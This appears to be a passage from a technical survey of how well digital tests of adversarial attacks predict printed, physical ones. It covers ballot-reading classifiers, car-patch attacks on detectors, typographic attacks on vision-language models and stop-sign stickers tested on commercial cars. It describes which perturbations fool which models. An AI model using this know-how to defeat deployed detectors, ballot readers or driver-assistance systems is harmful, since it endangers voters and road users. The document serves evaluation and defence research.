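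The six attacks differ in how they limit the noise. The $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the largest change to any pixel, so it can change every pixel slightly. The $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares. The $\ell_0$ attack limits how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes. One variant of the $\ell_0$ attack also limits the size of each change ($\ell_0+\ell_\infty$), and another places the changes where the picture already varies ($\ell_0+\sigma$).

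These limits have no common unit, so Kamal and colleagues asked six election-security experts to look at printed examples and choose the strongest noise they considered invisible. The table uses the experts' most common choice for each attack across all the models. Each cell gives robust accuracy on the digital images, then on the scans. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT | SVM |
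|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.500 / 0.540 | 0.500 / 0.583 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.500 / 0.708 | 0.000 / 0.971 | 0.499 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.603 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.000 / 0.946 | 0.000 / 0.989 | 0.498 / 0.503 | 0.500 / 0.552 |
| $\ell_0$ | 0.889 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| $\ell_0+\ell_\infty$ | 0.537 / 1.000 | 0.500 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.919 | 1.000 / 0.960 |
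| $\ell_0+\sigma$ | 0.500 / 0.999 | 0.558 / 0.975 | 0.930 / 0.963 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Half the images show blank bubbles and half show filled ones. Scores near 0.500 are common because a model often misreads every bubble of one kind and none of the other.

The $\ell_\infty$ attack fooled VGG-16 on every digital image and on none of the scans. The strongest attack in print was $\ell_1$, which fooled the model on 292 of the 1,000 scans but on only half of the digital images. The digital test was therefore wrong about both the printed success rates and the ranking of the attacks. For CaiT and the SVM, by contrast, the digital scores of the strong attacks were quite close to the printed ones.

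The ranking of the models changed too. Under the strongest attack on each, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were the most vulnerable on screen, both with a robust accuracy of 0.000. In print, they were the least vulnerable, at 0.708 and 0.971, compared with 0.501 for CaiT and 0.552 for the SVM. Someone choosing a ballot reader from the digital results alone would have rejected the two models that were most robust in print.

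### How well do the orders agree?

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how similar two orders are. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ attacks and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s rank in the digital test and its rank in the printed one. On CaiT, two pairs of neighbours swap places: $\ell_1$ with $\ell_2$, and the two variants of $\ell_0$. Four attacks therefore move by one rank each, and $\rho = 1-6\times4/210 = 0.89$. When attacks tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Calculated in this way from the table, it is 0.38 for VGG-16, 0.29 for ResNet-20 and 0.89 for the SVM.

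Six attacks are very few for such a calculation. A random printed order would give a correlation at least as high as CaiT's about once in 60 tries, and one at least as high as VGG-16's about once in five. A single attack can also change the result greatly. Removing $\ell_\infty$ from the comparison raises the correlation for VGG-16 from 0.38 to 0.79.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On CaiT, the digital scores for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ were within two images of each other out of 1,000, so their order means almost nothing. The correlation is high mostly because these three attacks worked and the three based on $\ell_0$ barely did. Kamal and colleagues count $\ell_1$ as the strongest printed attack on CaiT, but it beat $\ell_2$ by only two images.

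The printed attacks on ResNet-20 differ so little in strength that there is hardly an order to predict. The strongest left robust accuracy at 0.971, compared with 0.976 on clean scans. Accuracy under three attacks was 1.000, higher than on the clean scans, so the clean scans probably included different images. The reversal on VGG-16 is the only one in the table that is both clear and large.

Even the claim that $\ell_1$ is the strongest printed attack on VGG-16 is fragile, because it depends on how the experts' choices of attack strength are combined. The experts looked at examples for each model separately, and their most common choices for VGG-16 were twice as much noise for $\ell_\infty$ as the table uses, less than half as much for $\ell_1$, and ten changed pixels for $\ell_0$ instead of one. At those strengths, the printed scores are 0.960 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.944 for $\ell_1$, 0.946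 for $\ell_2$ and 0.901 for $\ell_0$. For $\ell_0+\ell_\infty$, the experts split evenly between a strength that scored 1.000 and one that scored 0.645.

The collapse of $\ell_\infty$ is much more secure, because it appears at several strengths.

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, digital | 0.914 | 0.257 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
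| VGG-16, printed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.607 | 0.500 |

The printed attack needed a limit of about 64 levels to have a substantial effect, while the digital one already had a large effect at 8. Curves like these are more informative than a ranking at a single strength because they show how much extra noise makes up for printing.

### Did the printer cause the reversal?

Kamal and colleagues passed every scan through a denoiser, so the printed scores also include its effect. They trained the denoiser on digital and scanned bubbles to reduce printing noise, and they don't describe denoising the digital images.

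The denoiser used to clean up the scans may help explain why the $\ell_\infty$ attack failed so completely. That attack changed each pixel by at most 6% of the full range, and the denoiser might well remove such faint noise along with the marks left by printing. The $\ell_1$ attack can put larger changes into fewer pixels, which might be harder to remove. On clean scans, the denoiser hardly helped VGG-16, raising its accuracy from 0.971 to 0.972, but it could still have erased much of the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

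The printer is also a plausible cause. A laser printer makes pale grey from scattered black dots, so it may not reproduce a faint change of shade in a single small pixel. It would help to separate the causes if the digital attacks were also passed through the denoiser and the classifier were also given the scans without denoising. If the digital $\ell_\infty$ attack failed after denoising, the reversal on VGG-16 would be weak evidence about the effect of printing.

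Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, that subtle noise is lost more easily, fits the failure of the $\ell_\infty$ attack on the two convolutional networks. By itself, it doesn't explain why an attack with the same limit on each pixel worked nearly as well in print as on screen against CaiT and the SVM. The patterns that fool those models may be coarser, or part of a pattern may be enough to fool them.

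### Copying the noise accurately was not enough

Kamal and colleagues then examined whether some attacks did better simply because the printer reproduced their noise more accurately. They compared the noise in each scan with the noise in the file, using three measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical error per pixel. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 when they match. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Purnekar and colleagues used to check their simulated scans. The table shows the results averaged over the four models.

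| | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_0+\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_0+\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is closer) | 0.062 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| KL divergence (lower is closer) | 5.71 | 12.18 | 0.52 | 22.70 | 22.49 | 22.71 |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.442 | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.250 | 0.455 |

None of the three measures predicted which attacks worked in print. The printed $\ell_0$ noise was closest to its original by RMSE and SSIM, but the $\ell_0$ attack had no effect in print on any of the four models. This is not very surprising, since the attack changed only one pixel and had little effect on screen either.

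The $\ell_1$ noise was less accurate than the $\ell_\infty$ noise by all three measures, yet on VGG-16, 58% of the $\ell_1$ attack's digital successes still worked when printed, while none of the $\ell_\infty$ attack's did. An attack's success in print seems to depend on whether the features that influence the model survive, which a measure that treats all pixels alike can't detect.

RMSE also includes a lot of error unrelated to the attack. The $\ell_0$ attack changes only one of the 2,000 pixels in a bubble image, so most of its RMSE of 0.054 must come from printing and scanning the rest of the image. Averaging over four models also hides large differences between them in whether an attack worked in print. A fairer test would compare the measures with printed success for each model separately, and only for attacks that had worked on screen.

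### On the roof or around the car

Patch placement can also reverse the ranking of attacks between simulated and printed tests. Du and colleagues compared how much their roof patch and the three strips around the car lowered YOLOv3's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. In their simulated test on a side street, the strips lowered the score by 81.4% on average and the roof patch by 71.2%.

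The printed strips were photographed only around parked cars in sunlight, so the fairest comparison uses roof patches under the same conditions. The roof patch reduced the average score more than the strips did on both cars, by 74.9% versus 57.1% on the grey car and by 71.5% versus 25.2% on the white car.

The simulation predicted the roof patch's printed effect almost exactly but overestimated the strips' effect, which was enough to reverse their order. Since the roof patch had 87% of the strips' effect in simulation, a loss of just 13% in printing would have erased the strips' lead.

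The simulation was less accurate in the car park, where Du and colleagues photographed only roof patches. The digital reduction there was 87.8%, while the printed reductions on three cars were 49.1%, 79.2% and 25.4%. The roof patch on the white car did about as badly as the strips around the white car in the street. With so few cars, it is hard to say how general the roof's advantage is.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee repeated the digital comparison and added a third placement, with strips along only the two sides of the car. Their table credits the printed results to Du and colleagues, so the study adds no new printed evidence for the reversal. It has no printed result for the new placement.

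Their digital results add something new because two measures rank different attacks as the strongest. Without a patch, the detector's mean AP was 56.22%.

| Digital test | Roof patch | Strips around | Strips at the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in objectness, % | 72.59 | 85.51 | 67.43 |
| Mean AP with the patch, % | 5.98 | 7.46 | 10.85 |
| Mean AP with a random pattern, % | 20.01 | 27.28 | 39.65 |

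The strips around the car reduced objectness the most, but the roof patch left the lowest AP. By AP, the roof patch was therefore the strongest attack in software, as it was in the photographs. It was stronger than the strips by only 1.48 points, but it was also stronger in all four of Woo and Lee's comparisons of the two, which include patches made with simulated weather and tests on images with simulated weather.

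The two measures also lead to different conclusions about whether simulating fog, rain and snow when making a patch helps. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't, because the patches made with simulated weather reduced objectness less. But AP was lower with those patches in all six comparisons, so they were stronger by that measure.

Woo and Lee also attribute the fall in AP mainly to the optimised patterns, not to the mere presence of an object on or near the car. This does not hold for the roof, where a random patch accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Optimised strips at the sides had the weakest effect but the largest advantage over a random pattern, so they would rank first if the random-pattern result were subtracted from each score.

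Woo and Lee suggest that the printed strips did worse because their effect depends on their position relative to the car. A small error in laying them out, or a change of viewpoint, alters that position, while a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but the strips were also only 20 centimetres wide, while the shorter side of the roof patch was 84 centimetres, so the camera may have lost more of the strips' detail. Photographing wider strips, and deliberately misplacing some of them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

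### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text. In a typographic attack, someone puts the wrong word next to an object, and some of these models rely on the word more than on the object. *SCAM* (2025) provides real scenes with handwritten attack words, clean versions of the same scenes, and synthetic versions with the same pairs of objects and words. Nine people made the real images with different phones, so the handwriting, lighting and backgrounds vary.

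*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, reports that SCAM tested 99 models and found that the attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average. It also reports that the synthetic attacks closely matched the handwritten ones. This is a far better match than most of the patches achieved, perhaps because a word has to stay readable across different handwriting and lighting. Nobody optimised the strokes for a particular model, so they contained no delicate pattern that a camera could destroy. The result is therefore weak evidence about printed patches that depend on such a pattern.

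*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests optimised patches on small vision-language models that draw a box around whatever a text describes. It finds that these models can be as vulnerable as older detectors. The patches are "physical" in that they use printable colours and tolerate changes of pose, but the study didn't print or photograph any of them. A comparison between two kinds of model needs a printed test, because on the ballots the models that looked weakest on screen were the strongest in print.

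## What each test counts as a success

A simulated score and a printed score can differ even when the model responds to the attack the same way in both tests, because the testers may count different things. Scores can depend heavily on which images are eligible. In their printed trial, Shrestha and colleagues put small decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without its decal from the same position. A pair qualified only if the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 outlined the bare vehicle well enough. Only 5 of the 24 pairs qualified, compared with 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images.

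If they had counted all 24 pairs, the decal could have appeared to work about 80% of the time, because the segmentation model had already failed on 19 of the bare vehicles. They report no success rate for segmentation in the printed test and give results only for the detector RetinaNet, which found the bare vehicle in 23 of the 24 pairs. They don't know why segmentation failed, but the toys filled more of the frame than the vehicles the model had learned from, and their surfaces reflect light differently from the rendered ones.

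### What an ordinary object would have done

A model may also miss a vehicle because something covers part of it, whatever the pattern. Net success corrects for this by subtracting the failure rate with a control of the same size, which for Shrestha and colleagues is an ordinary decal. In one run, the detector FCOS missed 5.3% of the eligible vehicles with the measured-ink decal and 4.9% with the ordinary decal, so net success was 0.053 − 0.049 = 0.004. More than nine tenths of the apparent success came from putting any decal of that size on the vehicle. Across the four detectors, this share ranged from about a third to nine tenths.

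Net success is the difference between two averages, so it isn't the share of vehicles that the pattern hid. FCOS could have missed 5% of the vehicles with the adversarial decal and a different 5% with the ordinary one, and net success would still be close to zero. Counting the vehicles that FCOS missed with one decal but not the other would reveal this.

The result also depends on which ordinary object the tester chooses. On SegFormer-B0, the measured-ink decal had a success rate of 0.127, the ordinary decal 0.001, and a plain grey square of the same size 0.082. Subtracting the ordinary decal's rate leaves a net success of about 0.126, so nearly all of the effect appears to come from the pattern, but subtracting the square's rate leaves only 0.045. Testing several plain objects and subtracting the highest rate would be safer.

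### Single images and best runs

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used such different rules for success in its simulated and printed tests that the scores can't be compared. The patch is meant to affect a model only while sound aimed at the camera disturbs its image stabiliser and blurs the picture. The paper tested a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object, and a creating attack, which makes it report one that isn't there.

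In simulation, they counted one image at a time. An attack succeeded only if the patch worked with the blur and had no effect without it. For the road test, they printed the patches and drove a small autonomous vehicle towards them at 5 km/h, recording about 300 frames per approach. The score was the success rate in the best run of consecutive frames,

$$f^{\max(n)}=\max_j\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{the attack works in frame }i+j],$$

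where $n$ is the length of the run and $j$ sets where it starts. The table gives averages over three detectors, each attacked with a patch made for it.

| Success, % | Simulated images | Best 50 frames | Best 100 frames | Best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding attack | 88.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Creating attack | 91.9 | 100 | 96.0 | 86.4 |

The printed hiding attack scored higher than the simulated one, but this doesn't show that printing helped, because a score of 100% in the best 150 of 300 frames guarantees success in only half of the approach. The printed creating attack scored higher than the simulated one over runs of 50 or 100 frames, but lower over runs of 150.

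The best run sets limits on the success rate for the whole approach. The creating patch for Faster R-CNN worked in 64% of its best run of 150 frames, or 96 frames. If the video had exactly 300 frames, the patch worked in at least 96 of them and at most 192, because neither half of the video can have more successes than the best run. The overall rate was therefore between 32% and 64%, and reporting it directly would have been more useful.

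The simulated averages cover eight kinds of object, some much harder to attack than others, while the printed hiding patches were all on a stop sign. The road score also did not require the patch to do nothing without the blur, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately. They attribute the lower scores at 15 km/h to a shortage of frames. An approach at that speed would last about three seconds and give roughly 100 frames, too few to fill a run of 150.

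Zhu and colleagues included one good control, the blur without the patch. The stop sign disappeared in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames, so blur alone wasn't enough. They did not include a control with an ordinary sticker on the sign and the same blur. They suggest that the hiding patch may work so well because it disrupts the sign's most recognisable features, and an ordinary sticker might disrupt some of them too.

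### Example photographs without a success rate

The evidence from printed tests of another attack, AdvAD, includes no score. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a patch made with two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and claim that it transfers strongly both to other detectors and from software to the physical world.

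The digital results support transfer to another detector. SSD, which wasn't used to make the patch, had a mean AP of 32.08% on MS-COCO photographs with the patch and 52.07% with a plain white one. The white patch was a sensible control because it lowered the score more than a grey or random-noise patch did.

The physical test used photographs of printed images that already contained the patch, and of printed patches placed in outdoor scenes with vehicles, in scenes with both people and vehicles, and indoors. The paper shows examples of detections with and without the patch and reports that AdvAD "consistently achieves high attack success rates". It gives no success rate for the physical test, no number of scenes or frames, and no rule for what counts as a success. It also doesn't name the detector used on the photographs, so a reader can't tell whether they show transfer to an unfamiliar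 model. The physical test did not include printed versions of the white, grey and noise patches used in the digital test.

The photographs show that the printed patch can work. But with enough pictures, the testers could get as many successful examples from a patch that worked in 5% of the frames as from one that worked in 95%. The claim of strong transfer to the physical world therefore has almost no quantitative support.

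### Keeping the scene the same

Most printed tests change the scene along with the patch. To prevent that, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, fixed nearly everything in place. A camera with locked focus, exposure and white balance filmed a green vase through a sheet of Plexiglas five inches away. They attached two-inch paper patches to the sheet and varied the vase's distance, the patch's position and the light bulb, which gave 20 conditions. In each condition, they recorded 500 frames with each of three optimised patches and 500 with a plain white square. They recorded frames without a patch only with the vase in the centre, and used these as the baseline for both patch positions.

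Their score is the average fall in detections from that baseline,

$$S(P,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\frac{f_{\varnothing,e}-f_{P,e}}{n},$$

where $E$ is the set of conditions, $n$ is 500, and $f_{\varnothing,e}$ and $f_{P,e}$ are the numbers of vase detections in condition $e$ without a patch and with patch $P$. A patch that hides a vase the detector would always have found scores 1. A negative score means that the patch helped the detector.

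| Patch | Score | Score minus the white square's |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, mixed training images | 0.536 | +0.295 |
| Optimised, ImageNet images | 0.424 | +0.183 |
| Optimised, ImageNet images, simpler objective | 0.135 | −0.106 |
| White square | 0.241 | 0 |

The white square did better than one of the optimised patches. Without the square for comparison, that patch's score of 0.135 would have looked like a modest success. Subtracting the square's score also cancels the baseline, so the right-hand column doesn't depend on how well the detector did without a patch.

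That baseline was sometimes poor. Under the LED bulb, with the vase one inch behind the sheet, the detector found the vase in none of the 500 frames without a patch, but in all 500 with the white square. In the same condition, one optimised patch made the detector draw two boxes on the vase in most frames, for a total of 955 detections in 500 frames. The published score includes both boxes, and counting each frame only once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to 0.469, even though the patch hid the vase no better.

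Another problem with the setup is that the patch stayed on the Plexiglas as the vase moved back, so it hid more and more of the vase from the camera. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that this may explain why almost every patch worked at 20 inches.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (November 2025) includes a test at a more realistic scale, with a screen and six cardboard cut-outs. The lighting is fixed, and the testers can change the pattern on the screen without moving anything. They film from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. The controls are a black screen and a patch of random noise.

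The score is the detector's highest confidence in each frame, averaged over the frames. This average keeps information that a success rate discards, but it can't be converted into a success rate. If a patch lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.6, the confidence may still be above the detection threshold in every frame or below it in many.

The screen makes the comparison between patterns fairer, but it emits its own light, so the room's lighting doesn't affect its colours the way it affects printed ones. Its range of colours also differs from a printer's. The testers therefore left the printability penalty out of their optimisation. Printing a few of the patches and putting them in the same frame would show whether the ranking on the screen also holds on paper.

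The testers also tried the patches on other detectors in the physical setup, but the paper omits those results because they were "not good enough to be reported". It does include the digital results for other detectors, so the patches appear to transfer to other detectors better than the complete results would show.

### How much does a run of failures prove?

Neighbouring frames share the same print, object, position and light, so they are not independent trials. In the vase experiment, most of the 500 frames for each combination of patch and condition repeated the same result. The number of detections was exactly 0 or exactly 500 in 53 of the 80 combinations. If each frame were an independent trial with, say, a 90% chance of detection, 500 detections in a row would practically never happen.

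A standard formula for grouped data estimates how many independent trials the frames are worth. With $N$ frames in groups of $m$, and a correlation $r$ between results in the same group, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For 500 frames of one scene with $r=0.9$, this gives about 1.1. Adding frames makes the estimate for that scene more precise but provides very little information about other scenes.

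The number of independent trials matters most when an attack never works. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the failures is the one at which this chance falls to a chosen small value $\alpha$, so

$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With the usual $\alpha=0.05$, this is a 95% upper bound.

Shrestha and colleagues applied the formula to their printed decals. The small models stood in for full-sized vehicles seen from the air, since an object a tenth the size at a tenth the distance looks equally large to the camera. Of the 24 pairs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the bare vehicle in all 21, and the decal never hid it, so the upper bound on the decal's success rate is $1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$.

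The simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead is 0.121, which is below the upper bound on the print's success rate. The 21 failed trials therefore don't rule out that the print works as well as the simulation. If the print's true success rate were 0.121, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. With 24 failures and no successes, the bound would have been 0.117, just low enough to exclude 0.121.

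Those failures couldn't have come from the other three pairs, which were all close-ups that corresponded to heights below the simulated range. In one, RetinaNet missed the vehicle without the decal. In another, the decal failed, and in the third it worked, lowering the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues report this success but reasonably exclude it because of its height. Including every eligible pair would give one success in 23 and raise the upper bound to about 0.19.

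The comparison with 0.121 is doubtful for another reason. The paper also reports simulated rates of 0.11 or less for all four detectors at every viewing angle, and RetinaNet's average over all views was 0.051. It doesn't explain how 0.121 fits with those figures. Ruling out a rate of 0.11 would take 26 independent trials that all failed, and ruling out 0.051 would take 58. If the true rate were 0.051, there would be a one-in-three chance of all 21 trials failing, so the printed test had little chance of detecting a difference from simulation.

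Even 21 overstates the number of independent trials, because the pairs came from only seven camera poses. If pairs from the same pose always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the upper bound would be 0.348. The detector's confidence fell by an average of 0.024 when the decal was present, and the 95% interval for that fall excluded zero. But one pose had a fall of 0.150, and without it the average was 0.003, so Shrestha and colleagues treat the fall as an anomaly. They estimate that about 100 eligible pairs would be needed to distinguish a rate of 0.121 from zero.

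The bound also applies only to the photographed setup, which was two toy vehicles seen from nearly overhead, with the decal on a pickup's cargo bed. A full-sized print outdoors would involve different surfaces, weather and a moving camera.

### From a missed frame to a missed sign

A driver-assistance system doesn't act on each frame separately. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects hiding attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They put adversarial stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park, then drove towards the signs at 5 mph. An attack counted as a success if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to respond to it.

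They reproduced three published attacks and made each with two detectors. Since each car recognises only certain signs, this gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, each tested three times. The attack always failed in 28 combinations and always worked in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers' transfer tests on other models was 51.6%. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors they were made for.

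Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One came from RP₂, the road-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The attack with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Success against research models therefore predicted poorly which attack would work on a commercial one.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. By the formula for zero successes, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Similarly, three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%, so "100%" overstates how much is known about the two attacks that worked. Those attacks were also compared with unaltered signs, so part of their success may come from a sticker covering some of the sign.

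Wang and colleagues propose that the overall rate is low partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose there are $k$ independent moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$. Then

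$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^k,\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p=0.9$ and $k=10$, if frames are independent, the hiding attack succeeds on 35% of approaches and the creating attack on almost all of them. If every frame gives the same result, both succeed 90% of the time. Real frames fall between these two cases, so the average success rate per frame isn't enough to predict what the car will do. When Wang and colleagues included the memory in their calculations, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

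A best-run score like the one for TPatch would be especially misleading for a car with this memory. The patch could hide a stop sign in 150 consecutive frames, but the car would still display the sign if it had detected it once beforehand.

Memory can't fully explain the failures, though. Both successes were against a car with sign memory, and all six versions of the attacks on the stop-sign function failed on the one car without it. The attacks may have failed on that car because its detector differs from the research models, or because the stickers lost too much of their pattern between the print and the detector. Finding out would require the detector's output for each frame, which the cars don't show.

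## Checking a simulation against photographs taken from the same position

A tester who can record the model's output for every frame can check a simulation directly by recreating each photograph in software and comparing the model's outputs for the two images. A photograph of the printed patch and a simulated image made for the same camera position form a matched pair. Because both tests then cover the same views, a difference in their success rates can't come from the mix of distances and angles. If the model and the rule for success are also the same, the difference must come from how the software and the camera formed their images.

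### How AdvScene makes its pairs

Yuan and Zhang used matched pairs to check AdvScene, their system for testing patches in 3D copies of real places. They chose seven scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. They photographed each object, with no patch on it, from many positions and used the photographs to build a 3D copy of the scene. The copy, made with a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, is a cloud of small, partly transparent coloured blobs that software can render from positions where nobody took a photograph.

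For each scene, they optimised a patch in one view, the anchor view, to make a vision transformer give the object a label they had chosen. Software then added the patch to the 3D copy by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones until a render from the anchor view matched the picture with the digital patch. The software kept the new blobs close to the surface, so the patch turns with the object and goes out of sight when a real one would.

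They also printed the same patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from various positions, taking about 305 images per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position, rendered the 3D copy from there, and ran the vision transformer on both images. They used no photographs of the printed patch to make the 3D copy, so these photographs are an independent test of the copy.

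The same test was also run on a flat overlay, which transforms the patch to fit the camera position and pastes it onto a render of the scene without a patch. The overlay and AdvScene use the same background, so they differ only in how they handle the patch.

The score for a set of pairs $B$ is the consistency,

$$\text{cons}(B)=1-\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{sim}}(B)-\text{ASR}_{\text{print}}(B)\big|,$$

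where the two attack success rates come from the simulated images and the photographs in $B$. Over all the pairs, the printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time. AdvScene gave 45.96%, for a consistency of 99.30%, and the overlay gave 51.72%, for a consistency of 93.54%. By this measure, the overlay is only slightly worse.

### What cancels out in the totals

The results look very different when Yuan and Zhang divide the pairs by distance and viewing angle, where 0 degrees is straight in front of the object. Consistency is in brackets.

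| Distance | Angle | Print, % | Overlay, % | AdvScene, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57 | 50.02 (87.45) | 58.55 (95.98) |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 (72.56) | 31.71 (98.51) |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 (40.34) | 0.00 (99.81) |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71 | 44.47 (83.76) | 63.74 (96.97) |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 (98.23) | 53.40 (95.56) |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 (88.71) | 61.63 (94.74) |
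| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70 | 13.89 (89.19) | 42.17 (82.53) |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 (88.09) | 34.79 (85.45) |

In close, steeply angled views, the overlay predicted success 59.85% of the time, but the print almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute the difference to the overlay's front-facing appearance. A correct perspective warp would have reduced that problem, so part of the error may come from this particular overlay rather than from pasting in general. Hingun and colleagues also found that simple pasting overstated success on road signs, although they compared it with another simulation.

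From the front, the overlay made the opposite error. It underestimated the printed patch's success by about 13 points under 1 metre and 16 points at 1 to 3 metres. Consistency for the whole set allows such errors to cancel. If $w_b$ is the share of the pairs in group $b$, and $d_b$ is the simulated success rate minus the printed one, then

$$1-\text{cons}(\text{all})=\Big|\sum_b w_b\,d_b\Big|.$$

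The overlay's errors in different groups partly cancelled, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The success rate of 0.19% in the close, steep group is about one success in 526, so the group must contain at least about 500 photographs. If the 305 images per scene are all photographs of the printed patch, that is about a quarter of the set, and this group alone would have made the overlay's total at least 14 points too high. The total was only 6.46 points too high because the overlay underestimated success in most of the other groups.

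Averaging the eight consistencies, with each group weighted equally, keeps errors in different groups from cancelling out. The average is about 81.0% for the overlay and 93.7% for AdvScene, a much clearer difference than in the totals.

The sign of the error is still worth reporting. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which compares a simulated surgical robot with a real one, uses the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. Across the eight groups, the mean bias error is +2.8 points for the overlay and +3.9 for AdvScene. This signed average alone would make the overlay look like the better simulation, so a tester needs both it and the unsigned average.

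AdvScene was least accurate beyond 3 metres, where its success rate was about 1.7 times the printed one. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the 3D copy or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. The renders may also have kept detail that the real camera blurred. The overlay was closer to the print in both of these groups, and at 1 to 3 metres between 15 and 45 degrees. AdvScene's errors at long range barely affected its overall success rate. If the set does contain 305 photographs of the print per scene, at most 13% of them came from beyond 3 metres, because a larger share would have put the overall printed rate below 45.26%.

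Distance alone may not explain the differences between the table's rows. At steep angles, the print succeeded 0.19% of the time under 1 metre and 66.89% at 1 to 3 metres, but moving away from a patch viewed at a steep angle shouldn't make it effective. More likely, the groups contain different objects, perhaps mostly books and envelopes in one and road signs in the other. Yuan and Zhang don't separate the results by scene, so errors on different objects could also cancel out within a group.

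Consistency can also be misleadingly high when attacks rarely work. If a printed patch succeeds 2% of the time, a simulation in which it never succeeds scores 98%. Even on the full AdvScene set, someone who guessed "success" at random 45% of the time would expect to score about 99.7%.

### Four kinds of agreement

A simulation can agree with a printed test in several ways, which support different decisions.

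| What agrees | What the tester compares | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | One success rate from each test | Estimating the overall rate for the same mix of views |
| Conditions | Success rates at each distance, angle or light level | Finding where a patch is dangerous, or estimating its success on another route |
| Images | The model's output on both images of each pair | Using renders in place of individual photographs, for example to follow a car's approach frame by frame |
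| Rankings | The order of several attacks or models | Choosing which attack to print or which model to use |

If the simulated images match the photographs, the results for each condition and the totals match too, but the results can match even when the images don't. Rankings can agree even when every simulated rate is far too high.

AdvScene's best evidence is that its success rates vary across conditions much as the printed ones do. Across the eight groups in its table, the correlation with the printed success rates is 0.94 for AdvScene and 0.26 for the overlay. Someone deciding where to place a camera could therefore learn much more from AdvScene than from the overlay, at least for these objects.

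The published figures say little about agreement image by image. Let $p$ be the printed success rate in a group, $q$ the simulated one, and $A$ the share of pairs in which the attack had the same outcome in both images. Then

$$|p+q-1|\le A\le 1-|p-q|.$$

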